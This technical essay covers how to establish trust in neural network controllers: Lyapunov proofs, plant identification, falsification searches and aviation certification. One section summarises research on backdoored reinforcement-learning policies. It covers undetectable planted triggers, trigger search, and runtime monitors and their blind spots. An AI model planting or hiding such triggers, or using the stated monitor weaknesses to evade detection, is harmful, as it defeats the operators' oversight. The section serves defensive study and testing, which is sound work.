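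The rate of change of x² is 2x(x + u), so for positive x we need x + u to be negative. Over the whole box from 0 to 1, the bound u ≤ −x gives only x + u ≤ 0, which allows zero. Splitting the box at 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half the second unit is off, so u = −2x and x + u = −x. In the upper half both units are on, so u = −1 and x + u = x − 1. Both are negative except at x = 0 and x = 1. Two more boxes cover negative x. The program would have needed more splits if the second unit didn't happen to switch on at the midpoint of the box.

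The function can't fall at x = 0, so no bound can show that it is falling there. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* leaves out a small ball around the target and uses the linearised loop inside it. For the Lorenz system, the ball's radius is 0.1 in scaled units, and the linear analysis is valid up to 0.83. For a magnetically levitated iron ball, the corresponding radii are 0.04 and 0.062, so the two parts of the proof only just overlap.

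With several state variables, a path might leave the box while the Lyapunov function V is still falling. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore certifies only the part of the box where V is below some level ρ. For every state x in the box, the program checks that either V(x) is at least ρ, or the next state is still in the box and V has fallen by at least a fixed fraction. If the check succeeds, any path that starts in the certified region stays there and converges to the target.

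Somebody also has to find V, which in recent work is often a second neural network trained together with the controller. One training method repeatedly searches for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the training data. Another, certified training, uses the verification program's bounds in the training objective. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, the tutorial reports that certified training produced a network five times faster to verify.

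Much of the evidence that Lyapunov proofs work thus comes from controllers that developers trained to be provable. Someone verifying a finished walking policy would have to find a Lyapunov function for a network that nobody designed to be provable. If the search failed, they wouldn't know whether the control loop was unstable or they had tried the wrong functions.

### Identifying the plant with an error margin

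If the plant's equations come from data, a proof has to allow for errors in them. Suppose identification of the toy plant shows that dx/dt = ax + u, but only narrows a to between 0.9 and 1.1. The program can treat a as another input and search boxes of x and a together. For positive x up to 0.5, the rate of change is (a − 2)x, which is at most −0.9x. For x between 0.5 and 0.9, it is ax − 1, which is at most 1.1 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.01. The loop therefore returns to zero from any starting point up to 0.9, for every plant within the margin. The uncertainty reduces the certified range by about a tenth.

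*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* extends this idea to several state variables. It assumes that the engineer knows which terms can appear in the plant's equations but not their coefficients. For the Lorenz system there are six possible terms, such as x₁ and x₁x₃, so exact measurements at six suitable points would determine all the coefficients, though the experiment used 300 points. The software then trained a controller and a Lyapunov function, each with 80 hidden units, and the dReal solver checked the Lyapunov conditions over a box in which each variable lies between −1 and 1. The box is small for the Lorenz system, which without control has two other resting points at x₁ = ±8.5.

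If the measurements contain errors, the engineer has to justify a limit on their total size, as in the water-tank experiment, and the Lyapunov conditions must hold for every set of coefficients that fits the data within that limit. The proof also assumes that the list of terms is complete, which is an even stronger assumption. If the real plant has a friction term that isn't on the list, the calculated margin doesn't cover the plant, and the proof's conclusion may be false for it.

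Lin and colleagues also derived a margin from data, for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. The researchers measured the network's errors on test images and calculated which starting states would be safe if the errors stayed within a given limit. The starting state they chose was safe for limits covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. The proof therefore doesn't cover some errors in the test data, or larger ones that new lighting or weather might cause.

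### Verifying directly from data

*Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) skips fitting a plant model and puts the recorded inputs and states directly into the stability conditions. The method still assumes that the plant is linear and the data contain no noise. Under those assumptions, a sufficiently varied record determines the plant completely, so skipping the fitting step does not relax the assumptions.

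One method relies on each unit's output lying between two lines through a common point. For a tanh unit with input z, these lines are 0 and z. A solver then looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function that works for every function between the lines. This method describes the network more coarsely than α,β-CROWN does.

The main example is a model of a car keeping to its lane, with four state variables and one input. Determining such a plant requires at least five samples. The problem had no solution with four samples, but with five or more the result was almost the same as with the true equations.

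The same example shows how quickly errors build up when bounds are chained. The car started within 0.1 of the lane's centre and had to stay within 2. Converted into distance, the method's bound was 0.1 after one step, 1.1 after two and 2.4 after three, so Wang and colleagues could prove safety for only two steps. The car may still stay in its lane after that, since the growth may come entirely from loose bounds. Wang and colleagues also propose proving that a set is invariant, meaning that no path leaves it. Such a proof covers all future time by checking a single step.

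In their second example, a network of 128 units trained by reinforcement learning controls a pendulum. The pendulum is nonlinear, so they recorded five samples within 0.01 radians of the target angle, where a linear equation is nearly correct. This proves local stability, but the data can't show how far from the target the stable region extends. In the printed equation, gravity pulls the pendulum back towards the target angle of 3.14 radians, so it would be stable without a controller. If the equation is printed correctly, the example is weak evidence that the method can certify a learned controller that has to stabilise an unstable plant.

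### Identifying the plant under a known controller

A developer who runs the controller on the real machine can use data recorded from it to model the plant. A plant model fitted directly to this data may be one that the controller wouldn't stabilise, even though the real loop is stable. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* avoids this by learning the response of the whole loop, then removing the known controller to get the plant model.

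In the toy loop, suppose the controller applies u = −2x + r, where r is a small test signal, so the real loop follows dx/dt = −x + r. The engineer knows the controller but not the plant, and fits a stable model dx/dt = −cx + r to the records of r and x. Substituting r = u + 2x turns this into a plant model, dx/dt = (2 − c)x + u. If the fit gives c = 1, this is the true plant, which is unstable by itself. An error in c makes the plant model wrong, but the controller still stabilises the model for any positive c, because 2 − c is less than 2.

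The paper proves a general version for nonlinear systems with memory. Each plant that the controller stabilises corresponds to exactly one stable loop response, and each stable response gives such a plant. The software can therefore train a neural network of a type that is always stable, without checking the loop separately. The controller must be stable, and a small change in its input must cause only a proportionally small change in its output. A ReLU network without memory meets both conditions if it outputs zero at rest, but a controller that adds up past errors without limit does not.

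Fitting from r also reduces the bias that feedback causes, because the test signal is independent of the measurement noise. For linear systems, under standard conditions, the fit converges to the true plant even if the noise model is wrong. For nonlinear systems, a bias remains that is roughly proportional to the square of the noise. In the paper's experiments, the method identified unstable plants on which methods without the built-in guarantee diverged.

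The method assumes stability, so a stable fitted loop is not evidence that the real loop is stable. The paper also gives a statistical bound on the model's average prediction error with limited data, but a Lyapunov proof for the real plant would need a bound on the largest error.

### What the certificates assume

The table compares what each method takes for granted about the plant with what it has established.

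| Work | Assumptions about the plant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | Known equations, bounded disturbances | Safety and arrival at a goal, up to 6 state variables, 10 to 50 steps |
| Lin and colleagues | Known equations, bounded errors in perception | Safe starting states, 3 state variables, up to 20 seconds |
| *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* | Known terms with unknown coefficients, data exact or with bounded errors | Convergence from a small region, 3 state variables |
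| Wang and colleagues | Linear equations, exact data | Stability with 4 state variables, safety for 2 steps |
| *Neural Closed-Loop Identification* | The known controller already stabilises the plant | Stability of the fitted loop only |

Cassie's 20 degrees of freedom each have a position and a velocity, so the robot's state has at least 40 variables. Its policy is larger than the rover's network, but the plant is probably the bigger obstacle. Splitting a box once along each of 40 variables produces about a trillion smaller boxes. A program may not have to split along all of them, but it would still need equations for the robot with a justified error margin. Those equations change whenever a foot lands or slips, unlike the equations for any plant in the table.

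## Can testing find failures that are rare or hidden?

Proofs like those in the previous section don't yet work for robots as complex as Cassie, so engineers have to rely mostly on tests. Ordinary tests and fitted models describe typical behaviour, and a rare failure hardly changes the test results or the model.

### Why a good fit can hide exceptions

Suppose a controller's output has a typical size of 1, and a fitted model predicts it perfectly except on one action in 100,000, where the model is wrong by 2. The mean squared error is 4/100,000, so the typical error is 0.6% of the output. On the scale used for Cassie, this is a fit of 99.4%. But at 50 actions per second, the controller takes an unpredicted action about every 33 minutes.

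Capturing these exceptions barely reduces the error that a fitting program minimises, because they add only 0.00004 to it. An engineer could look at the largest errors instead of the average, but that works only if the data contain an exception. If exceptions occur at random, a ten-minute recording has a 26% chance of containing one.

### Failures nobody planted

In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for rare failures in two standard simulated tasks. A weak motor has to swing a pendulum up and keep it upright, and a moving cart has to do the same with a pole. For each task they trained a deep network by reinforcement learning, then fitted simpler controllers to its actions and tuned them for reward. These were short algebraic formulas and small networks, with 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25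 for the cart. They also tested a pendulum formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published earlier.

A simulator advances in small time steps. It can update the pendulum's angle using either the old velocity or the newly calculated one, and both rules approach the same physics as the steps get shorter. Cyranka and colleagues trained with one rule and tested with both. The table gives the average return over 100 episodes; the best possible return is zero.

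| Pendulum controller | Rule used in training | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network of 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |

With the training rule, the formula did as well as the deep network and all 100 plotted runs ended upright, but some runs never settled with the other rule.

Cyranka and colleagues looked for the worst starting states with an evolutionary search, which simulates a batch of states, picks out those with the largest total penalty and samples the next batch around them. With the training rule, the worst total for one of their own formulas was −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. That is a penalty of π² per step, the same as for hanging motionless, and their formulas output zero in that position. A slight nudge would get the pendulum moving, because near that position the formulas push in the direction of motion. An endless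 swing that attracts nearby paths is a more serious problem, because a nudge doesn't end it.

A long simulation can't prove that a swing repeats forever, and rounding errors might have created the swing. Cyranka and colleagues therefore wrote equations in which each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, so any exact solution is a swing that repeats forever. They started from an approximate solution and used a correction step like Newton's method. If that step moves the approximate solution by at most 10⁻⁹, and at least halves the distance between any two nearby points, an exact solution exists within 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the approximate one. They checked conditions of this kind by computer, using interval arithmetic to account for rounding.

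They proved that the published formula has endless swings under both rules at time steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds, so the swings are unlikely to be a side effect of coarse simulation. The formula's good record in training may instead have depended on the coarser step of 0.05 seconds. They also proved that one of their own formulas has an endless swing even in the simulator used to train it.

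The deep networks were more robust but still had failures. On the cart task, with half the usual time step, the network's average return was 761 out of a possible 1,000, with a standard deviation of only 18. Yet the search found a starting state that led to a total penalty of about 396,000 over 2,000 steps. A cart moving at about 20 metres per second with its pole upright would produce a penalty of this size. The rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track was switched off during the search, so an ordinary test would have stopped much earlier. This failure was also found in simulation and not proved, because the intervals widened too quickly for such a large network. The endless motion that was proved for the deep network was a small wobble that reduced the reward only slightly.

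Summary statistics can show signs of rare failures. In one test of the 25-neuron network, the penalty had a mean of 1,413 and a standard deviation of 9,670 over 100 episodes. Those figures could come from 99 episodes near 450 and one near 97,000, so the worst case should be reported along with the mean.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more of these failures. Two small tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, but the results show a risk in replacing an unreadable network with a readable formula that has the same average return.

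### Falsification

The evolutionary search closely resembles falsification, in which an optimiser looks for inputs that make a system break a stated requirement. The tester turns the requirement into a margin, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the top speed in that time. Each input has seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6, so the margin is 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which breaks the requirement.

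In ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, random search never found a violation. A language model given the requirement and the input names found one on its first attempt in all ten runs. This approach needs names for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for anything inside a network.

An engineer who identifies a controller wants a model that is accurate throughout the range of use, but falsification requires only one input that leads to a violation. A search that finds no violation is much harder to interpret than one that does, because the search method may have been unsuited to the problem. The table shows this for four requirements on systems with neural controllers. Each entry is the number of runs out of ten that found a violation, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

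| Requirement | Random search | Language model | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitating magnet settles after a change of target | 10 (39) | 1 (97) | 10 (2) |
| The same, with a looser tolerance | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) |
| Magnet's position in the first three seconds | 0 | 10 (1) | 10 (192) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) |

The language model was at a disadvantage because Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped it after 100 simulations per run. If random search used its full budget on the steam condenser, it tried 15,000 inputs without finding a violation. By the calculation for statistical guarantees, we could then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 5,000 random inputs breaks the requirement. That claim may well be true, even though FReaK needed only 45 simulations on average to find a violation. A failure can be very rare among random inputs and still be easy to find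 for an optimiser, or for a person who wants to cause it.

FReaK, the most successful tool in the table, relies on identification. It adds variables so that it can fit a linear model, as in the later study of bipedal robots, and uses the model to choose the next input. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) use a nonlinear model in a similar way. They run the system once, fit a small neural network to its dynamics and convert the network into a formula. An optimiser then finds the input for which the formula predicts the worst violation, and they try that input on the real system. If the system meets the requirement, they add the new record to the data and refit the model.

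In tests on the levitating magnet, every run found violations of the first two requirements in the table within four rounds. For the third, six of ten runs found a violation, after 4.8 experiments on average.

This use of identification doesn't need a bound on the model's error. If the data cover too few states, the model may predict a violation that doesn't happen, but checking the prediction takes only one experiment, which also provides data where the model was wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that an input is safe, however, the optimiser may never test it, so the method can find failures but can't show that there are none.

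### Searching for planted behaviour

An optimiser works best when the margin shrinks as the inputs get closer to a failure. The margin would not shrink this way for a controller that behaves perfectly until one particular combination of inputs appears. Someone who tampers with a controller's training may be able to produce this behaviour deliberately. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and the input that activates it a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for classifiers and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program that can only query a model can find certain planted behaviours.

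Many triggers are easier to find than that. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers that consist of a sequence of actions by an opponent or another user. The tester needs a simulator and query access to the policy, but not its weights. The program builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulates the policy's response to each and concentrates on branches where the reward falls. It then replays promising sequences to check that they reliably cause the bad behaviour.

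Chen and colleagues tested the method on policies with known backdoors. In two tasks, simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" race against an opponent. In a third, a policy manages a mobile phone network. The table gives the percentage of searches that found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second policy to look for triggers.

| Policy | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
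|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Ant | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

The method reported no triggers in policies without backdoors. Its detection rates also let us calculate how much a search that finds nothing should lower our suspicion. If we start with a 10% chance that a policy contains a trigger of the hardest kind in the table, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 3%. But this calculation applies only to triggers like those tested, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare ones. The search also looks for a loss of reward, so it would miss a robot that completes its task by a forbidden route unless the tester had defined this as a failure. It could also miss a trigger that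 depends on events before the test began, like the counter described earlier.

Once the search has found a trigger, a planner can detect it and replace the policy's action. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 35% to 53%, compared with 47% for a policy without a backdoor. For the ant, the win rate reached only 31%, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the policy. The planner does not protect against triggers that the search did not find.

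### Monitoring during operation

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to find the trigger in advance, but it has to detect the resulting behaviour in time. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records 20,000 episodes of the policy in an environment without triggers, then fits a Gaussian process to them. This is a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, which is low near the recorded behaviour and grows further from it. During operation, the monitor calculates the uncertainty for each new observation and action, without needing access to the policy's weights. A high value suggests that something unusual is happening.

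Guo and Huang tested the monitor on seven games. A randomly chosen triggered step had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal step about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor worked slightly better when a separate hand-written rule caused the bad behaviour, while several methods that look for learned triggers did no better than guessing.

The monitor is still far from usable as an alarm for rare events. In a test against a newer kind of backdoor, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. If one step in 10,000 were triggered, it would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for every correct one. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help, but an unusual and harmless situation could also set off several in a row.

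Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty, but the proof assumes that these steps lie further from the recorded behaviour than normal steps do. That assumption might not hold for a planted behaviour made of ordinary-looking actions in ordinary-looking situations. The monitor only detects problems, so engineers also have to supply a safe response. In these games, a triggered policy usually took at least seven to ten bad steps to lose, which left time to intervene, but there may be less time when a robot is about to fall.

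With access to the weights, a monitor can also use the network's internal activations. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this on a policy that had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. A particular arrangement of lava squares was the backdoor trigger. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of 64 neurons during 10,000 episodes without triggers. The classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes with the trigger, with false alarms in 3% of the others. This kind of monitoring doesn't require knowing what any neuron represents, so it remains possible when conceptual interpretation fails.

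### Limiting inputs and controlling training

Engineers can also restrict a controller's inputs, which leaves fewer cases to test, but this can hide information the controller needs. Suppose we limit the observation of x in the toy loop, dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, to between −0.4 and 0.4. The control input u then never exceeds 0.8 in magnitude, so the loop can recover only from starting points within 0.8 of zero, instead of within 1.

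Filtering out suspicious inputs is also difficult. Vyas and colleagues tested an earlier filter that keeps only the parts of an image that resemble normal game images. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen, but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick in Breakout. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to a classifier's inputs, which can cancel the effect of small planted changes. The defender has to know how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. Enough noise to stop a large change might also make the classifier useless on normal inputs.

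Controlling how a network is trained can prevent tampering, so that it doesn't have to be detected afterwards. In principle, a company that trains a network for a customer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, and that producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach works best if the customer specifies the procedure and the company only supplies computing power. If the company also designs the training, it is much harder to say what a correct procedure would be. The customer can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor, because some backdoors survive it.

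A proof of honest training would not rule out accidental failures. The pendulum and cart controllers that Cyranka and colleagues studied had failures even though nobody had tampered with them. A customer would therefore still need to search for failures and monitor the controller in use.

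## What does aviation accept as evidence about controllers it cannot read?

Aviation has always relied on human pilots, who are controllers that nobody can read. To predict how a pilot and a new aircraft would behave together, engineers fitted equations to pilots' responses without explaining what happens in the brain. Regulators now have to decide how much evidence of this kind to accept for learned components.

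### The pilot as a controller

McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote a 1930 report that called a mathematical treatment of the pilot almost impossible, because a pilot who follows one rule in one aircraft will follow another in the next. During the Second World War, the engineer Arnold Tustin made progress by studying people who aimed a power-driven gun. He described each operator's output as the response of a linear equation to the error the operator saw, plus a remnant, which is whatever the equation misses.

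In the standard experiment, a subject watches a display that shows only the error, which is the gap between where a simulated aircraft points and where it should point. The subject moves a stick to close the gap. The target's motion looks random, and is often a sum of ten sine waves, so that the subject can't anticipate it. The experimenters then change the simulated aircraft and repeat the test.

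The table shows results for one highly trained instructor pilot. The experimenters found the delays by sliding one recorded trace over another until they matched. Kc is the aircraft's sensitivity to the stick.

| Simulated aircraft | Response to a constant stick input | Pilot's output is proportional to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc/s | Turns at a steady rate | The error | 0.14 s |
| Kc/(s − 2) | Diverges, even after the stick is released | The error | 0.07 s |
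| Kc/[s(s + 3)] | Builds up to a steady rate | A mix of the error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Kc/s² | Turns faster and faster | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |

The sine waves also help explain the remnant. A fixed nonlinearity would put power at particular frequencies that the input lacks, as in the silent-frequency test. McRuer and Krendel report that pilots' remnant is instead spread smoothly over all frequencies. They conclude that pilots probably vary from moment to moment in how quickly or strongly they respond. They also warn that the feedback bias described earlier is perhaps the most common mistake in this kind of work.

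### The crossover law

The pilot in the table behaves differently in each aircraft, but the combination of pilot and aircraft hardly changes. In the first row, the pilot's response multiplied by the aircraft's is Kp·e^(−0.14s) × Kc/s, where Kp is the pilot's gain. In the last row it is Kp·s·e^(−0.43s) × Kc/s², which simplifies to Kp·Kc·e^(−0.43s)/s. Both have the same form. McRuer and Krendel call it the crossover model:

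Yp(jω)·Yc(jω) = ωc·e^(−jωτ)/(jω).

Yp is the pilot's response and Yc the aircraft's, both at a frequency of ω radians per second (one cycle per second is 6.28). The letter j stands for the square root of −1, and dividing by it delays a sine wave by a quarter of a cycle. The delay τ includes the time the pilot needs to see the error, decide and move. At the crossover frequency, ωc, a wave that travels once round the loop comes back at its original size. Slower waves come back larger, so the loop corrects them well. Much faster waves come back so small that the pilot has little effect on them.

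In the time domain, the law means that the aircraft's attitude changes at a rate equal to ωc times the error the pilot saw τ seconds ago.

Later experiments measured the two numbers more carefully, with targets that moved at up to 2.5 radians per second. For an aircraft that turns at a steady rate, the fitted values were ωc = 4.75 radians per second and τ = 0.18 seconds. A pilot with these values corrects an error of one degree at 4.75 degrees per second, starting 0.18 seconds after the error appears. For an aircraft that keeps accelerating, the values were 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds. Pilots respond more slowly with this aircraft because they have to judge how fast the error is changing.

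A designer can use the law to predict performance before anyone builds the aircraft. If the target has equal power at all frequencies up to ωi, the mean squared error is roughly (ωi/ωc)²/3 of the target's mean square. With ωi = 2.5 and ωc = 4.75, this is about 9%, so the typical error is about 30% of the typical target movement.

This regularity is a property of the loop that the pilot and aircraft form together. If a designer doubles the aircraft's sensitivity, pilots roughly halve their own gain and the crossover frequency stays about the same. A model of the pilot alone would fail in the next aircraft, but a model of the pilot and aircraft together would still work. The four equations for the walking robot Cassie also described a loop that was simpler than its controller. But a network with fixed weights has no general tendency to readjust when the machine changes, so we can't assume that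 the equations would still hold for a modified robot.

### Where the law stops working

The law describes an attentive, well-practised pilot following an unpredictable target. It is inaccurate far from the crossover frequency, and at low frequencies individual pilots differ in consistent ways. If the target's movement has a pattern, pilots learn it and act in advance. When a task needs only occasional corrections, they ignore small errors. When the target moves too fast, they respond less strongly, because chasing it would increase the error. McRuer and Krendel need additional models for several of these cases.

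The most dangerous exception is pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive so late that they sustain the oscillation instead of stopping it. Under the law, the loop is stable only if ωcτ is less than π/2. With ωc = 4.75, the total delay must stay below 0.33 seconds, and the pilot's own delay is already 0.18 seconds. Another 0.15 seconds in the flight computers and actuators would be enough to keep an oscillation from dying away, unless the pilot responded less strongly.

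Real aircraft have had delays this long. *System Identification Methods for Aircraft Flight Control Development and Validation* (Tischler, 1995) describes ADOCS, a Black Hawk helicopter with experimental digital controls. Its pitch response had an equivalent delay of 0.238 seconds, although experience suggests it should not greatly exceed 0.12 seconds. Researchers considered similar delays in roll a key contributor to pilot-induced oscillations in demanding tasks such as landing on a slope.

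A pilot with time to practise could adapt to the longer delay, but the law can't describe an oscillation that starts before then. Tischler notes that an actuator can also add a large equivalent delay when it reaches its maximum speed. This can happen in the middle of a manoeuvre, while the pilot is still flying as if the aircraft responded quickly.

### Gain and phase margins

Engineers use two numbers to state how close a loop is to such an oscillation. If they cut the loop at one point and send in a sine wave, the wave that comes back normally opposes the original. If the loop adds a lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle, the returning wave reinforces the original instead. The oscillation sustains itself if the returning wave is also the same size as the original.

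The phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the total to 180 degrees at the crossover frequency. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before a wave with a lag of 180 degrees came back at full size. If the aircraft is unstable by itself, the loop also has a second gain margin, which limits how far the gain can fall.

We can work out both for the pilot with ωc = 4.75 and τ = 0.18:

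1. At the crossover frequency, the factor 1/(jω) causes a lag of 90 degrees. The delay adds 4.75 × 0.18 = 0.855 radians, or 49 degrees.
2. The total is 139 degrees, so the phase margin is 41 degrees.
3. The lag reaches 180 degrees when ωτ = π/2, which is at 8.73 radians per second.
4. The loop's gain there is 4.75/8.73 = 0.544. The gain margin is 1/0.544, or 1.84, which engineers would write as 5.3 dB.

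If the aircraft's computers added another 0.1 seconds of delay, the phase margin would fall to 14 degrees and the gain margin to 1.18, or 1.4 dB.

A common rule of thumb for automatic flight controls is a phase margin of at least 45 degrees and a gain margin of at least 6 dB, a factor of two. The practised pilot falls just short of both, even without the extra delay. As Tischler explains, the formal minimum margins in MIL-F-9490D, a 1975 American military specification, depend on frequency and flight speed. The specification requires larger gain margins at frequencies where the aircraft's structure bends. Below the minimum operating speed, one of its entries requires 6 dB of gain margin and no phase margin. At 1.15 times the limit speed, the aircraft only has to be stable with its normal gain and phase.

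### Measuring margins in flight

Engineers usually measure these margins with a frequency sweep, a chirp that the pilot or a computer applies to one of the controls. A sweep of the ADOCS helicopter took about two minutes, and ground staff watched the data live to make sure the aircraft stayed within its limits.

For each frequency, engineers also calculate the coherence, which is the share of the output's power that a linear response to the input accounts for. For ADOCS, it was above 0.8 from 0.2 to 8 radians per second. Low coherence can mean that the input was too weak, the noise was too strong or the response was nonlinear, but unlike the silent-frequency method, it doesn't show which.

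Tischler gives the margins of a large single-rotor helicopter, measured with a computer-generated sweep. The crossover frequency was 2.0 radians per second and the phase margin was 28 degrees, below the specification's recommended value. At that frequency, 28 degrees corresponds to about 0.24 seconds of extra delay. The smallest gain margin was 15 dB, well within the specification, at a frequency where the tail boom bends. Finding the low phase margin did not require examining how the controller computes its commands.

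Engineers also fit equations to the sweep data and validate them on other manoeuvres. Tischler recommends repeating these measurements from early design to flight testing, so engineers have a record to consult when a problem appears. These methods don't depend on who or what controls the aircraft, so engineers could run the same sweeps with a neural network in the loop.

### A neural network on an F-15

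NASA combined identification with neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. According to Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, a conventional optimal controller moved the control surfaces, not the networks. One network, trained in advance, replaced large tables of aerodynamic data. It gave the controller predictions of how the aircraft would respond, such as how strongly its nose pitches when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) changes.

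The training data for this network mistakenly described the aircraft with square engine nozzles, when it flew with round ones. The team realised this only after flights in 1999, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. When the project resumed in 2001, the engineers left the mistake in place to see whether a program that identified the aircraft during flight would find it. A second network would learn the program's corrections and recall them whenever the aircraft returned to the same flight conditions.

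The program was meant to estimate 26 aerodynamic quantities, but the engineers reduced this to 13 because the pilot's inputs moved several control surfaces together, which made their effects hard to separate. For the tests in 2003, they also designed a 15-second automatic manoeuvre that moved the surfaces at independent frequencies. The table shows the corrections from two of these manoeuvres.

| Quantity | First manoeuvre | Second manoeuvre |
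|---|---|---|
| Effect of angle of attack on pitching | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Effect of the tail surfaces on pitching | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Effect of angle of attack on vertical force | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Effect of the tail surfaces on vertical force | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The corrections for pitching agree closely. The first changed the network's original value by more than 50%. The corrections for vertical force are much less consistent, but they are small compared with the original values.

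The corrected values also made a simulation match a separate flight test more closely. In the simulation, they improved handling by more than two points on the Cooper–Harper scale, on which test pilots rate an aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). This improvement is a prediction, because during the flights the system only recorded the corrections and didn't pass them to the controller.

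This is a success for identification, because it exposed a large error in what a network had learned, and no one had to look for concepts inside the network to find it. But it worked because every output was a physical quantity that engineers could measure independently. A policy that turns observations directly into control movements has no such outputs. Engineers can compare its commands with those of another controller, but there is often no single correct command.

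The F-15 also carried a safety monitor that checked the networks' outputs against known limits and switched the experimental system to a simpler mode if the outputs fell outside them. This check didn't require an explanation of the outputs, but engineers had to know what range of values was reasonable.

### What regulators asked for in 2026

Engineers trace each part of ordinary aircraft software back to a requirement, but trained networks don't fit this process. In a presentation on their draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that people can't directly understand such a model's complex design or trace its details to its intended functions. Their draft relies instead on evidence about the data, the training process and the model's measured performance. They describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance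 at set thresholds and with accepted levels of error.

So the committee accepts behavioural evidence about a model that nobody can read, but only together with evidence about how developers made it, and only for limited uses. The standard's first issue covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and does not allow the model to keep learning in service. It also goes no higher than assurance level C. Aviation's levels run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, so the standard would not cover a network whose failure could by itself cause a crash.

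A rough calculation suggests why testing might support level C but not level A. Safety guidance for large aircraft has traditionally aimed for fewer than one catastrophic failure (level A) in a billion flight hours and fewer than one "major" failure (level C) in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the level C target would require about 300,000 hours without a major failure, by the formula for statistical guarantees given earlier. A hundred aircraft flying day and night could complete those hours in four months, but they would need about 3,400 years to support the level A target in the same way.

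The committee planned to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard. It had hoped to publish the first in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft due by the end of the year. The page also gave June 2027 as the target for a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

In November 2025, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it says respond to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation. According to 120magl, the first proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service.

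In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence authorities should ask for. An applicant should define what the system is for and where it may operate, and show how it performs in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. Authorities should ask whether the training data represent those conditions, whether the model works on new data, whether small disturbances disrupt it, and how the operator will detect problems in service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk.

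EASA does ask for explainability, which it defines as giving users and authorities the information they need to understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. This does not require conceptual interpretation, such as naming the parts of a network. A developer could meet part of the requirement with system identification, for example by measuring the range of speeds in which a controller follows commands accurately, but would still have to show that those limits are correct.

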